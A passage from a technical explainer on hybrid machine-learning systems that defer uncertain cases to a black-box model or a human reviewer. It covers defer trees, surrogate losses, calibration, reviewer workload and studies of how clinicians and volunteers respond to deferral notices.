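The 30-year-old keeps more weight because his record is probably more informative about the deferred group. The link between prior crimes and reoffending is unlikely to differ much between ages 25 and 30. Giving him some weight provides more examples of that link for training the next tree and the next fallback, while the many older people with clean records no longer dominate the training.

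The formula also solves an optimisation problem. For a fixed total weight across the training cases, weights proportional to (1 + distance)^(−γ) minimise the weighted average of log(1 + distance) plus 1/γ times a penalty for departing from equal weights. A larger γ reduces the penalty, so the weight can concentrate more near the deferred region. Heile and colleagues tried values of γ from 0 to 8 and chose among them by accuracy on validation data.

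One weakness of the measure is that it treats all the restricted features as equally important, so ten percentile points of a feature that hardly affects the outcome count as much as ten points of one that affects it a great deal.

### Reading a decision made by the third tree

A sequence of defer trees is equivalent to a single rule list. Each leaf that predicts becomes a rule whose conditions are the answers on the path to it. The first tree's rules come first, then the second tree's, and so on, with the fallback as the default. The list gives the same results as the trees because the leaves of one tree never overlap, so a case that the first tree defers matches none of that tree's rules and moves on to the second tree's. Three trees, each with six leaves that predict and two that defer, make a list of 18 rules plus the default.

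Each rule in the list has at most as many conditions as the deepest tree has levels, because a single leaf is enough to decide a case. But in the voting forests described earlier, a single rule can need hundreds of conditions. Each tree in that proof votes according to whether an odd number of its features are present, so changing any one feature reverses its vote.

Short rules make the sequence look simpler than it is. A rule from the third tree applies only to people whom the first two trees deferred, so the full reason for a decision includes how the person reached that tree. The reader can find this reason by following one path through each tree, without checking all the earlier rules. For example, a person might answer three questions before the first tree defers, four before the second defers, and three more before the third predicts. The third tree's prediction is based on the last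 three answers, but the full reason also includes the seven that led the first two trees to defer.

A person who wants a different result has to consider all ten answers, because a change that reverses the third tree's prediction might also change an answer in the first tree, which could then decide the case itself and give the original result.

With a limit of ten levels per tree, a case that reaches the third tree could face 30 questions, though the typical number is much lower. Heile and colleagues found as a rule of thumb that a sequence of trees with 50 leaves in total asks an average of about seven questions per case. That average includes the many cases that the first tree decides, so cases that reach the third tree usually face more.

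Some tests in the later trees may be redundant. For example, if someone reaches the second tree through a branch for people aged 18 or under, testing whether they are 23 or under adds nothing. Heile and colleagues' software can remove such tests by expanding the sequence into one large tree, where each path includes the results of all earlier tests. The expanded tree gives shorter explanations but is larger overall. Three trees with eight leaves each have 21 splits as a sequence. If two leaves defer in each tree, the expanded version has 7 + 14 + 28 = 49 splits before any simplification. An organisation could publish the sequence for people who want to study the whole system and use the expanded tree to print the reason for each decision.

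Training the fallback mostly on the cases that all the trees defer can make it smaller. The software can also remove every condition whose answer is the same throughout the deferred region. On Phishing, these two steps cut the conditions XGBoost checks per deferred case from about 4,070 to 1,990, which is still far too many to read.

### One larger tree with an adjustable cut-off

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpret When Possible*, also combine a tree with a black box, but they use a single tree without "defer" leaves. They train it in three stages with guidance from the black box. The system measures how far each new case lies from the tree's decision boundary, where the prediction changes from one class to another, and sends cases close to the boundary to the black box.

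The main advantage is that an organisation can change the cut-off distance at any time without retraining either model, for example to defer fewer cases when a paid black box becomes more expensive. In a Multistage Defer Tree, the "defer" leaves are part of the trees, so changing the deferral rate usually requires retraining with a different η.

As with a confidence threshold, the drawback is that closeness to the boundary does not show that the black box would do better. The reason for a deferral is also harder to follow than the path to a "defer" leaf, because the reader has to find the nearest point at which the prediction changes, which may lie under a different branch, and compare its distance with the cut-off.

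This is the tree of 100 to 1,000 leaves mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues call it compact and report that it is less complex than traditional decision trees, while Heile and colleagues call it complex. Both descriptions can be fair, because a tree grown without limits on a large dataset can have many thousands of leaves.

Tracing one case down a tree of this size is easy. In a balanced tree, the path has about seven questions for 100 leaves and ten for 1,000, which is no longer than the path of a case decided by a third small tree.

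An auditor who wants to understand how the system treats everyone has a harder task. At 40 rules to a page, a tree with 1,000 leaves fills 25 pages. The auditor could check each rule but would struggle to notice that two rules ten pages apart treat similar people differently. For this purpose, 1,000 leaves are too many and 100 are borderline.

Large trees also need a lot of data. The COMPAS experiments described earlier trained on 3,690 records, 60% of the 6,150 total. A tree with 1,000 leaves would average fewer than four of these records per leaf, far too few to support a prediction, while one with 100 leaves would average about 37. Trees with 1,000 leaves suit big datasets, and Li and colleagues tested their system on large-scale data as well as on a standard benchmark.

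A sequence of trees can also grow too large to read. Heile and colleagues trained theirs on Churn with many combinations of η and τ. When the penalty for each split equaled the penalty for errors on 0.001% of the training cases, raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the deferral rate from 66% to 22% and then 17%. The last two of those systems had about 190 leaves. With a split penalty 50 times as large, the deferral rate stayed at 100% up to η = 0.01 and dropped to 14% at η = 0.05. The smaller split penalty made it easier to choose a deferral rate but produced systems that few people would read in full.

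The training software therefore lets users limit the number of leaves in each tree, in the whole sequence and in the expanded tree. Heile and colleagues set these limits very high, at 129 leaves per tree and 500 in total, mainly to exclude extreme settings. An organisation that has to explain its system to the public would need much lower limits, based on how much its readers can follow.

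## Deferring to a person

The methods for training rule lists and defer trees need the fallback's answer on every training case. Human reviewers have usually judged only some of those cases, and they may decide differently once they know a model has passed a case to them. But they can be right more often than any model that works from the record alone, because they can learn things outside the record, such as what a patient says during an examination.

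### When a person should decide

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the deferral rule with the lowest possible system error. For a case with features x, it is:

defer if P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

As with Chow's rule, the proof works case by case. If the system keeps the case, the best it can do is predict the most likely outcome, and if it defers, it is right whenever the person is. If each review has a cost c, this becomes the earlier rule for a fallback that makes mistakes, and the system should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c.

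The person's chance of being right is an average over all cases with the same record. If 100 patients have identical records and a doctor who examines them gets 85 right, the chance is 85% for each patient. The doctor may be certain about some and guessing about others, but the system has to decide whether to defer before the doctor examines them.

A model's low confidence is not enough reason to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide. Conversely, a case on which the model is 90% sure should go to a doctor who is right about 97% of such cases, provided the doctor has time.

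### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show with a constructed example that this can fail when the classifier has to be simple. In their data, the person is always right about the larger of two groups, whose outcomes no straight line can separate, while a straight line works well for the smaller group. A linear classifier trained on everybody is likely to fit neither group well. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier fit only the smaller group, while a second straight line sends the larger group to the person. A large neural network might have fitted both groups anyway, so separate training mainly hurts small models such as scorecards.

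Madras and colleagues train both parts by minimising a sum over the training cases, in which s is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for any other:

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss + s × γ

The last term is an optional penalty for each deferral. If the person's loss were the same on every case, the sum would reduce to the fixed penalty per deferral in Chow's rule.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS and on health insurance records. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so neural networks stood in for the decision-makers, and each received one piece of information that the main model lacked. In one test, the researchers reversed 30% of the stand-in's predictions for younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system then deferred fewer younger defendants and more older ones. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model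 or the stand-in alone. Accuracy rose over roughly the first 40% of deferrals, whereas a system with a fixed penalty for deferring gained about as little from its first 10% of deferrals as from its last 10%.

These tests show that training can identify where a decision-maker is reliable. They do not show how much a real judge would add, because the extra information on COMPAS was whether the defendant later committed a violent offence. No judge could know that at the time, and it reveals the correct answer for every defendant who committed one.

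The simplest version of the method puts two thresholds on the model's score and defers the cases in between, so the deferral rule is readable if the model is. The neural network version adapted to the unreliable stand-in, but this one could not, because it treats people with the same score the same way whatever their ages.

### A loss function that includes deferral

Training by gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, and a count of errors does not, since a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count as it was. Mozannar and Sontag therefore built a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss, by treating deferral as one more possible outcome. The model computes a score for each outcome and another for deferral. A softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is:

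−log(share of the true outcome) − [person was right] × log(share of deferral)

The square bracket equals 1 if the person was right about that case and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the true outcome's share grows. The second term counts only when the person was right, and it falls as the share of deferral grows. The shares have a fixed total, so in those cases raising one of these two shares leaves less for the other. In use, the system takes the option with the largest share.

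A short calculation shows why minimising this loss leads to the best deferral rule. Among cases with the same record, let outcome i have probability ηᵢ and let q be the person's chance of being right. The average loss weights the log of each outcome's share by ηᵢ and the log of the deferral share by q. These weights add up to 1 + q, and the loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to them:

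share of outcome i = ηᵢ / (1 + q)  share of deferral = q / (1 + q)

If an applicant is 70% likely to repay and the loan officer is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39 for repayment, 0.17 for default and 0.44 for deferral. The system correctly defers, because the officer's 80% accuracy is higher than the 70% chance that predicting repayment would be right. The result assumes a model flexible enough to produce these shares for every record, which a short scorecard may not be.

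Mozannar and Sontag also suggest multiplying the first term by a weight α on cases that the person gets right. With α below 1, the classifier concentrates on cases where the person makes mistakes. However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the guarantee holds only for α = 1.

### The calibration fault and its repair

Verma and Nalisnick found a fault in the probabilities this loss produces. If d is the share the softmax gives to deferral, the formula above implies that the person's chance of being right is d / (1 − d). In the loan example that gives 0.44 / 0.56, or about 80%. But the softmax can produce a d above one half, and a d of 0.6 implies a 150% chance of being right.

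Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on CIFAR-10 with an artificial expert who was correct on 75% of the images in five classes and 20% in the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the system estimated a chance above 100% that the expert was right. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the average gap between the estimates and how often the expert was right was still 7.58 percentage points.

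Their fix replaces the single softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each outcome and another for whether the person is right. Each question has its own logistic function, so every answer lies between 0 and 1, and the last answer directly estimates the chance that the person is right. The loss is the sum of an ordinary yes-or-no loss for each question. This cut the average gap to 3.01 points. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, again with an artificial expert, the estimates of the expert's error were also much closer to the truth, and accuracy at a given limit on deferrals was about the same as or better than with other methods.

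An organisation that only wants to know which side is more likely to be right may not notice the fault, since the comparison of shares can still be correct. The fault matters once the organisation assigns a cost to each review or compares two reviewers, because both need real probabilities. With the repair, the outcome probabilities no longer add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-vs-all methods may do worse when data are scarce or one outcome is rare. Both conditions are common where people have reviewed few cases.

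### Two scorecards

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) train a linear classifier together with a linear deferral rule. This amounts to two scorecards, one that predicts the outcome and one that decides which cases go to a person. A lender's second scorecard might give two points for being self-employed and one for a credit history shorter than a year, and defer anyone with two points or more. Applicants could work out in advance whether a person would see their case. These linear models can also run on features computed by a neural network, but then neither scorecard is readable.

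Finding the best pair of classifier and deferral rule is hard. When a linear classifier with no errors exists, a standard method finds one quickly. Mozannar and colleagues prove that when a deferral rule must be learned too, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate clearly below 50%, even if a perfect linear pair exists, unless NP equals RP, which is widely believed to be false. They also built an artificial problem with a perfect linear pair, and none of the earlier methods they tried found a good one.

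Their solution is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which commercial solvers exist. Each training case gets a variable r, which is 1 if the system defers the case, and a variable t, which is 1 if the classifier is wrong about it. The classifier's errors count only on cases it keeps, so for each case it adds (1 − r) × t to the total error. Solvers handle products of variables badly, but because r and t are both 0 or 1, this product equals the larger of 0 and t − r, which linear constraints can express. With 5,000 training cases the program has 10,000 yes-or-no variables, and Mozannar and colleagues say that it scales only to problems of moderate size. They offer a new surrogate loss for larger ones.

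The program also accepts direct limits, such as a maximum deferral rate or equal system error across demographic groups. The table shows whether a person can read both parts of each method.

| Method | Classifier | Deferral rule | Both readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, Madras and colleagues | any model with a score | two cut-offs on the score | yes, if the classifier is |
| Joint training, Madras and colleagues | neural network | neural network | no |
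| Softmax loss, Mozannar and Sontag | usually a neural network | one extra score | only with linear scores on readable features |
| One-vs-all loss, Verma and Nalisnick | usually a neural network | one extra score | only with linear scores on readable features |
| Exact linear pair, Mozannar and colleagues | scorecard | scorecard | yes, on readable features |
| Defer tree, Heile and colleagues | small tree | "defer" leaves | yes |

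Heile and colleagues define a defer tree for any fallback, and the loss at a "defer" leaf depends only on the fallback's errors there. Recorded human decisions could therefore replace XGBoost's predictions in a single tree. A sequence of trees is harder to adapt because the method refits the fallback after each tree, and an organisation can't retrain its staff in the same way.

### Few recorded decisions

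Training a system to defer requires both a person's decision and the true outcome for each case. If experts determine the outcome, a different expert should supply the decision. In the chest X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, three or more radiologists agree on the correct diagnosis and another radiologist supplies the decision, so each training image needs at least four radiologists. Mozannar and colleagues give this expense as a reason to use linear models, which need fewer examples.

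An organisation with few records can still decide whether to defer a confidence band if its reviewers have a large advantage there. Suppose reviewers have judged 100 past cases from each band of the 10,000-case example. Their 20% error rate in the low band would have a standard error of 4 percentage points and is 12 points below the transparent model's. Their 10% error rate in the medium band would have a standard error of 3 points and is only 4 points below the model's. These records justify sending the low band to reviewers but are too few to decide about the medium band. Reducing the medium band's standard error to one point would take 900 reviewed cases.

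Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives more data per type of case, but the resulting rule cannot account for one reviewer being better than another.

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows that an organisation cannot learn the best deferral rule just from labels marking which past cases should have gone to a person, but can if it records the errors of both the model and the person. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 of the model's errors and introduces 25 new ones in one group of 100 cases, and corrects 20 and introduces none in another group of 100. Labels marking the cases where the reviewer did better would favour the first group, by 30 to 20. But the reviewer removes a net 5 errors from the first group and 20 from the second, so the second is the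 better group to defer.

### Choosing among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the best rule gives each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost, which is their chance of error plus the cost of their time, measured in errors. If a generalist's review costs 0.02 errors and a specialist's costs 0.08, the specialist should get the case only when their chance of error is more than 0.06 lower than the generalist's.

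| Type of case | Transparent model | Generalist | Specialist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 | generalist |
| Unusual | 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | specialist |

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends surrogate losses to deferral among multiple experts and proves guarantees for them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes training the predictor and the routing together from a two-stage version, in which the predictor already exists and only the routing is trained. The two-stage version suits an organisation that has already published its scorecard and doesn't want to change it.

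The shortage of data is worse when there are several reviewers. If 30 reviewers have made 3,000 recorded decisions, each has made about 100, or about 25 in each of four confidence bands. An organisation can reduce the problem by grouping reviewers, for example by specialty, and estimating one error rate per group. These estimates go out of date as reviewers gain experience or tire.

### Room for 2,000 reviews

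When the deferral rule selects more cases than the reviewers can handle, the reviewers should start with the cases that have the largest expected gain. In the 10,000-case example, the transparent model and the reviewers differ by the following amounts.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors avoided per 100 reviews | Errors avoided by reviewing the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 12 | 240 |
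| Medium | 1,500 | 4 | 60 |
| High | 2,500 | 1 | 25 |
| Very high | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

With room for 2,000 reviews, only the low band goes to the reviewers. The transparent model makes 440 errors on the 8,000 cases it keeps and the reviewers make 400 on the other 2,000, so system error is 8.4%, compared with 10.8% without reviews. Hiring enough staff for another 1,500 reviews would avoid 60 more errors and lower system error to 7.8%. Each extra review would avoid, on average, a third as many errors as each of the first 2,000. With room for only 1,200 reviews, system error would be about 9.4%.

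A cap on the deferral rate does not cap reviewers' hours. A system that defers 20% of cases sends reviewers 2,000 cases when 10,000 arrive and 2,600 when 13,000 arrive. If the extra cases leave less time for each review, the reviewers' error rate may rise. An increase in that error rate from 20% to 26% would halve their advantage in the low band.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) capped the share of images a system could defer, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs contain no animal. A group of neural networks scores each image, and the system defers any image whose score falls between two thresholds. Bondi and colleagues tried all pairs of thresholds on a grid and kept the most accurate pair that stayed within the cap. When the system deferred 1% of images, the model was right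 about 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, and spend three hours instead of 302. The saving in hours is probably overstated. The 302 hours is based on ten seconds per image, but they also say that an easy image takes about one second. At that speed, checking everything would take about 30 hours.

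### How reviewers react to deferral

Most studies estimate a system's accuracy by combining the model's past predictions with people's past decisions. This assumes that reviewers decide a deferred case as they would have without the system. Two experiments tested that assumption.

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, showed each of them 80 images that the model had deferred, and asked whether an animal was present. A quarter of the images came with no message about the model. The rest came with a message that the model had deferred, its prediction, or both. Participants answered correctly for 58.4% of the images with no message and 61.9% of those marked only as deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image.

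Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's accuracy on average, from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. People followed the model more when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the same images that the model got wrong.

The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which somewhat overstates the harm, because the model was right on 57.7% of all the images the system deferred. At that rate, if the two effects stayed the same size, showing predictions would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. It would start to help once the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. In the low band of the 10,000-case example, the transparent model is right on about 68%, so showing its predictions might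 help reviewers there, but the margin is too small to rely on without a test.

The experiment also showed that deferred cases can be hard for people. Participants did no better than a coin toss on images that the model got wrong, and did worse when they saw its prediction without being told that it had deferred. In earlier labelling of all kinds of images, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time. A person's overall accuracy, like any other fallback's, may therefore not show how well they will do on deferred cases.

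Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine hospital patients who were short of breath and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which could be present. The first three cases came without model predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. For the rest, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions that the experimenters knew to be wrong and a few correct ones. The table covers the decisions where the model would have been misleading.

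| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice of deferral | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the notice to mean that the disease was absent, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Seeing predictions for the other diseases may also have brought those diseases to mind more easily. For these patients, a missed treatment can be more harmful than an unnecessary one, so accuracy alone would not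 show the more serious effect.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference. Every clinician judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the change. The experimenters also used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no real deferral rule can do.

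The two studies reached different results on whether it helps to tell people that the model has deferred. Bondi and colleagues asked one question per image, which resembles a hybrid that hands over a whole case. Jabbour and colleagues had the model answer some questions about a patient and defer others, which resembles a benefits office where rules settle some conditions of a claim and staff judge the rest. Neither study gave people a readable reason for the deferral, so neither shows how reviewers would react to a rule or a scorecard total.

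In the 10,000-case example, if reviewers' error rate rose by 7 points after a notice of deferral, as the clinicians' did, they would make 140 more errors and system error would increase from 8.4% to 9.8%. Before setting a threshold, an organisation can measure this effect on its own reviewers by sending them a random half of the test cases with the notice and the other half without it.

### Choosing what reviewers see, and correcting their answers

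*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing both an expert and the information that the expert receives. Suppose reviewer A misjudges 15% of suspected frauds, but only 5% after seeing the customer's transaction history, and obtaining the history counts as much as 3 percentage points of error. Reviewer B misjudges 10% with or without the history. B is the better choice if neither sees the history, but A with the history is better still, with a total of 5% + 3% = 8%. The best policy finds the information, possibly none, that gives each expert the lowest total, and then picks the expert whose total is lowest.

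Training the two choices with separate losses multiplied together can go wrong. In one of their examples, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with the extra information, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first expert is better when used alone, but one such loss gives the first a score of 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, and so favors the second, which has the lower score. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use.

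Their own method can also train on records for which nobody bought the extra information. It uses one expert working without that information as a reference, and learns every other option's error rate separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The method had the lowest average loss at every price tested on two datasets, one of them for fact-checking. These results may be slightly optimistic because they come from development data that was also used to choose the reference expert. Training also needs every expert's answer to the same case with and without the extra information. Software can provide both answers, but a person will remember the case when answering it a second time.

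Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, start from the observation that an inaccurate expert can be useful if the errors are predictable. For example, a forecaster might follow daily changes in temperature well but always be 3 degrees too high, with other errors that add 1 to the average squared error. The raw forecasts then have an average squared error of 3² + 1 = 10. If the system's own prediction has an error of 4 and consulting the forecaster adds a penalty of 1, the system does better on its own, with 4 against 11. Subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast lowers the forecaster's total from 11 to 2, so consulting the forecaster becomes the better choice.

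Their algorithm learns to correct the experts' answers over time. Its early corrections are poor, so a good expert can seem not worth asking, and if the system stops asking, it gets no more answers to learn from. The algorithm therefore estimates how much of the observed loss could come from unfinished corrections and keeps asking experts who might be worth asking. On four test streams, it had a lower total loss than seven methods that used the answers uncorrected.

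The guarantee assumes that asking for an answer changes neither the answer nor the outcome. This is reasonable for a weather forecast. But a valuer who learns that the system takes 10% off every estimate could start adding 10%, and the correction would then have to be learned again. Correcting an answer also weakens the case for using a person, since the reviewer can explain their own figure but not the one the system finally used. A fixed correction such as "subtract 3 degrees" is still easy to state, but the one Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues chose for their experiments has four coefficients, and its size varies with how far the expert disagrees with the system's own prediction.

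## Share of cases handled on tabular data and in clinical use

On tabular data, hybrids often come close to a black box's accuracy while their transparent part decides 70% to 90% of cases. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, each of which tested at least one method designed by its own authors. The black boxes they used on tabular data were all tree ensembles, not neural networks. In hospitals, doctors use short rules to decide which injured patients can skip an X-ray or a scan, and trials of these rules show how much of their coverage remains in practice.

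### Hybrids built from rules

Ferry and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits of each dataset. On Adult Income and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS matched the black box's accuracy up to about 70% coverage with all three black boxes. The four example models from one ACS split, compared earlier, covered 64% to 76% of cases at 72.8% to 74.0% accuracy. On COMPAS, hybrids with lower coverage beat the black box, as the three-rule example did.

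In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, Wang and Lin (2021) measured how accuracy changed with coverage on four datasets, using a single split of each. They also trained several trees and rule models, all with fewer than 30 leaves or rules, to decide every case.

| Dataset | Records | Best black box, % correct | Best small tree or rule model, % correct | Hybrid's accuracy as coverage rises |
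|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 48,842 | 86.2 | 85.0 | almost flat up to 50% coverage |
| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 90.4 | 88.6 | rises slightly up to 80%, then drops fast |
| Shopping coupons | 2,017 | 77.4 | 67.8 | falls steadily |
| Police stops | 80,755 | 70.2 | 67.9 | falls steadily |

On the delinquency data, a hybrid with one rule for each answer used its rules to decide 80.0% of the children's cases. Its overall accuracy was 90.6%, against 90.4% for XGBoost alone. A linear hybrid used its linear model for 85.5% of cases, with the same overall accuracy. The test set has about 805 children, so the rule hybrid's lead over XGBoost is about two children. Rules can decide most of these cases with no visible loss of accuracy, but the result is not evidence that the hybrid is more accurate than XGBoost.

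On the coupon and police datasets, accuracy falls as soon as the transparent model starts handling cases, so each organisation would have to decide how many more errors to accept in exchange for readable reasons.

A hybrid's coverage also needs comparing with what a transparent model could do alone. On the census data, the two-rule hybrid described earlier covers 71.6% of people and is right on 85.0% of all cases. A C4.5 decision tree was also right on 85.0%, and it covered everyone with fewer than 30 leaves. The hybrid's readable part is shorter, at nine conditions, but an organisation whose readers can follow a one-page tree would gain nothing from the hybrid, because the tree is just as accurate and gives a reason for every decision.

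### A case study on heart disease

Wang and Lin also built hybrids to predict whether a patient would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. Of the 12,907 patients in their data, 8.5% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who developed the disease above a random patient who did not. A random forest had the highest AUC of three black boxes, 0.766, so they used it as the fallback. They assumed that doctors or patients would accept at most 25 conditions in the readable part.

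One of the resulting hybrids has five rules with 19 conditions in total and covers 51% of patients. Each rule gives a probability of disease, such as 3% for patients who don't have hypertension and meet two limits on other measurements. The largest rule on the "disease" side covers 20% of patients and gives them a 13% risk, which is only about one and a half times the average. These patients get a readable reason for their raised risk, but about seven in eight of them would stay free of the disease.

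Wang and Lin give this hybrid's "accuracy" as 74%. If they mean AUC, which they use in the rest of the case study, the hybrid is a little worse than the random forest. If they mean the share of correct answers, it is far worse than predicting that nobody will develop the disease, which would be right for 91.5% of patients. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of a hybrid when the outcome is this rare.

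A linear model with 19 non-zero weights, trained with Lasso, had a higher AUC than some of the hybrid rule sets. It also scores every patient without deferring any, so a user who can read it has no reason to choose one of those hybrids. Wang and Lin point out that other users may find multiplying and adding 19 numbers too complicated and prefer rules they can check at a glance. The hybrids are still useful for those users. A chart of only hybrids would hide this difference between users, so Wang and Lin recommend plotting every model that a particular user would accept.

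### Defer trees on 25 datasets

Heile and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing defer trees with an XGBoost fallback on the 25 datasets described earlier. For each limit on deferral, they chose the setting with the best validation accuracy among those that stayed within the limit. They checked the limit on the test records, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Checking it on the training records gave nearly the same results, because the deferral rates on the two sets of records differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on average on every dataset.

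With deferral limited to 25% of cases, sequences of defer trees came within one point of XGBoost on 23 of the 25 datasets. They rarely deferred the full 25%. On the 24 datasets with published deferral rates, they deferred about 12% of cases on average and decided about 88%.

A single tree was already within two points of XGBoost on 17 of the datasets in these averages, so a hybrid could improve little on it there. The other eight datasets are a better test. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the single tree and XGBoost the hybrid closed.

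| Dataset | Coverage | Hybrid, % correct | XGBoost, % correct | Shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (house prices) | 79% | 91.0 | 91.0 | 99% |
| Phishing (fraudulent websites) | 81% | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98% |
| Spambase (spam email) | 81% | 95.0 | 95.3 | 90% |
| Wine (quality scores) | 80% | 87.9 | 88.6 | 85% |
| Tic-tac-toe (finished games) | 97% | 98.9 | 100.0 | 82% |
| Madeline (contest data) | 89% | 86.3 | 87.0 | 76% |
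| Magic (telescope signals) | 77% | 87.6 | 88.5 | 70% |
| Rl (contest data) | 86% | 79.7 | 82.8 | 53% |

On California and Phishing, the trees decide about four cases in five and the system loses almost no performance. On Rl, the hybrid is still three points behind. It deferred only 14% of cases, which suggests that none of the available settings produced a good model with a deferral rate close to the 25% limit.

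On tic-tac-toe, part of the hybrid's gain over a single tree must come from its small trees. The hybrid makes 5.1 fewer errors per 100 games than the single tree but defers only 3.2 games per 100 to XGBoost, so at least 1.9 of the 5.1 must come from games that the small trees decide. A sequence of small trees can therefore be more accurate than one tree even without a black box. Heile and colleagues tested this by replacing XGBoost with another single tree, and in most cases the fully transparent sequence did much better than one tree.

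When allowed to defer up to about 40% of cases, the sequences come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. The 40% figure is probably due to Rl, the only dataset on which they are still more than two points behind at the 25% limit. The older hybrids tested, including hybrid rule sets and both versions of HybridCORELS, could not come within two points on every dataset without deferring most cases.

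### How fair the comparison was

Some of this advantage may come from how Heile and colleagues set up the test. They tried 2,520 combinations of settings for their own method and 60 to 270 for each of the older rule-based hybrids. Trying more combinations raises the chance of finding an accurate model just inside a deferral limit. They gave HybridCORELS ten minutes per combination, whereas Ferry and colleagues had given it an hour. They also wrote their own version of Frost and colleagues' method because they could not find an exact description of how it generates candidate rules.

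The methods also differ in how long their explanations may be. The older hybrids used rules with at most two or three conditions, while a path in a defer tree could have up to ten. Longer rules can describe more complicated regions, so the trees had an advantage unrelated to the search algorithm. This doesn't invalidate the result for someone who accepts paths of that length, but someone who wants two-condition rules should not expect to cover 80% of cases at XGBoost's accuracy.

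Adult Income is the one dataset that all three studies used, and their results on it agree fairly well:

- Ferry and colleagues matched the black box at about 70% coverage.
- Wang and Lin covered 71.6% with two rules and lost 0.6 points against AdaBoost.
- Heile and colleagues covered 78% and lost 0.3 points against XGBoost.

Agreement between separate teams is more convincing than any one result. However, on this dataset a single tree that decides every case trails XGBoost by only one point, so high coverage there is weak evidence about harder problems.

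None of these studies used a neural network as the fallback on tabular data. TabPFN, the pre-trained network described earlier, beat XGBoost by 1.5 points on Churn. The hybrid with XGBoost as its fallback scored within 0.1 points of XGBoost there, so it was also about 1.5 points behind TabPFN. A stronger fallback might make the hybrid more accurate on the cases it defers, but the trees would then have to meet a higher standard on the cases they keep.

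### Rules that spare patients a test

A clinical decision rule is a short checklist that identifies patients who can safely skip a test. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, call for an X-ray of an injured ankle only if certain points on the bone are tender or the patient cannot take four steps. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule*, describe them as a tool for excluding fractures without imaging.

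These rules work like a hybrid whose transparent part can give only one answer, "no serious injury". Patients who don't get that answer have an X-ray or scan, which is the fallback. This fallback is much more accurate than those in the hybrids above, so nearly all of the system's serious errors are injuries that the rule misses. Doctors therefore look first at the rule's sensitivity, the share of injured patients it sends for imaging. Its specificity, the share of uninjured patients it spares from imaging, largely determines coverage.

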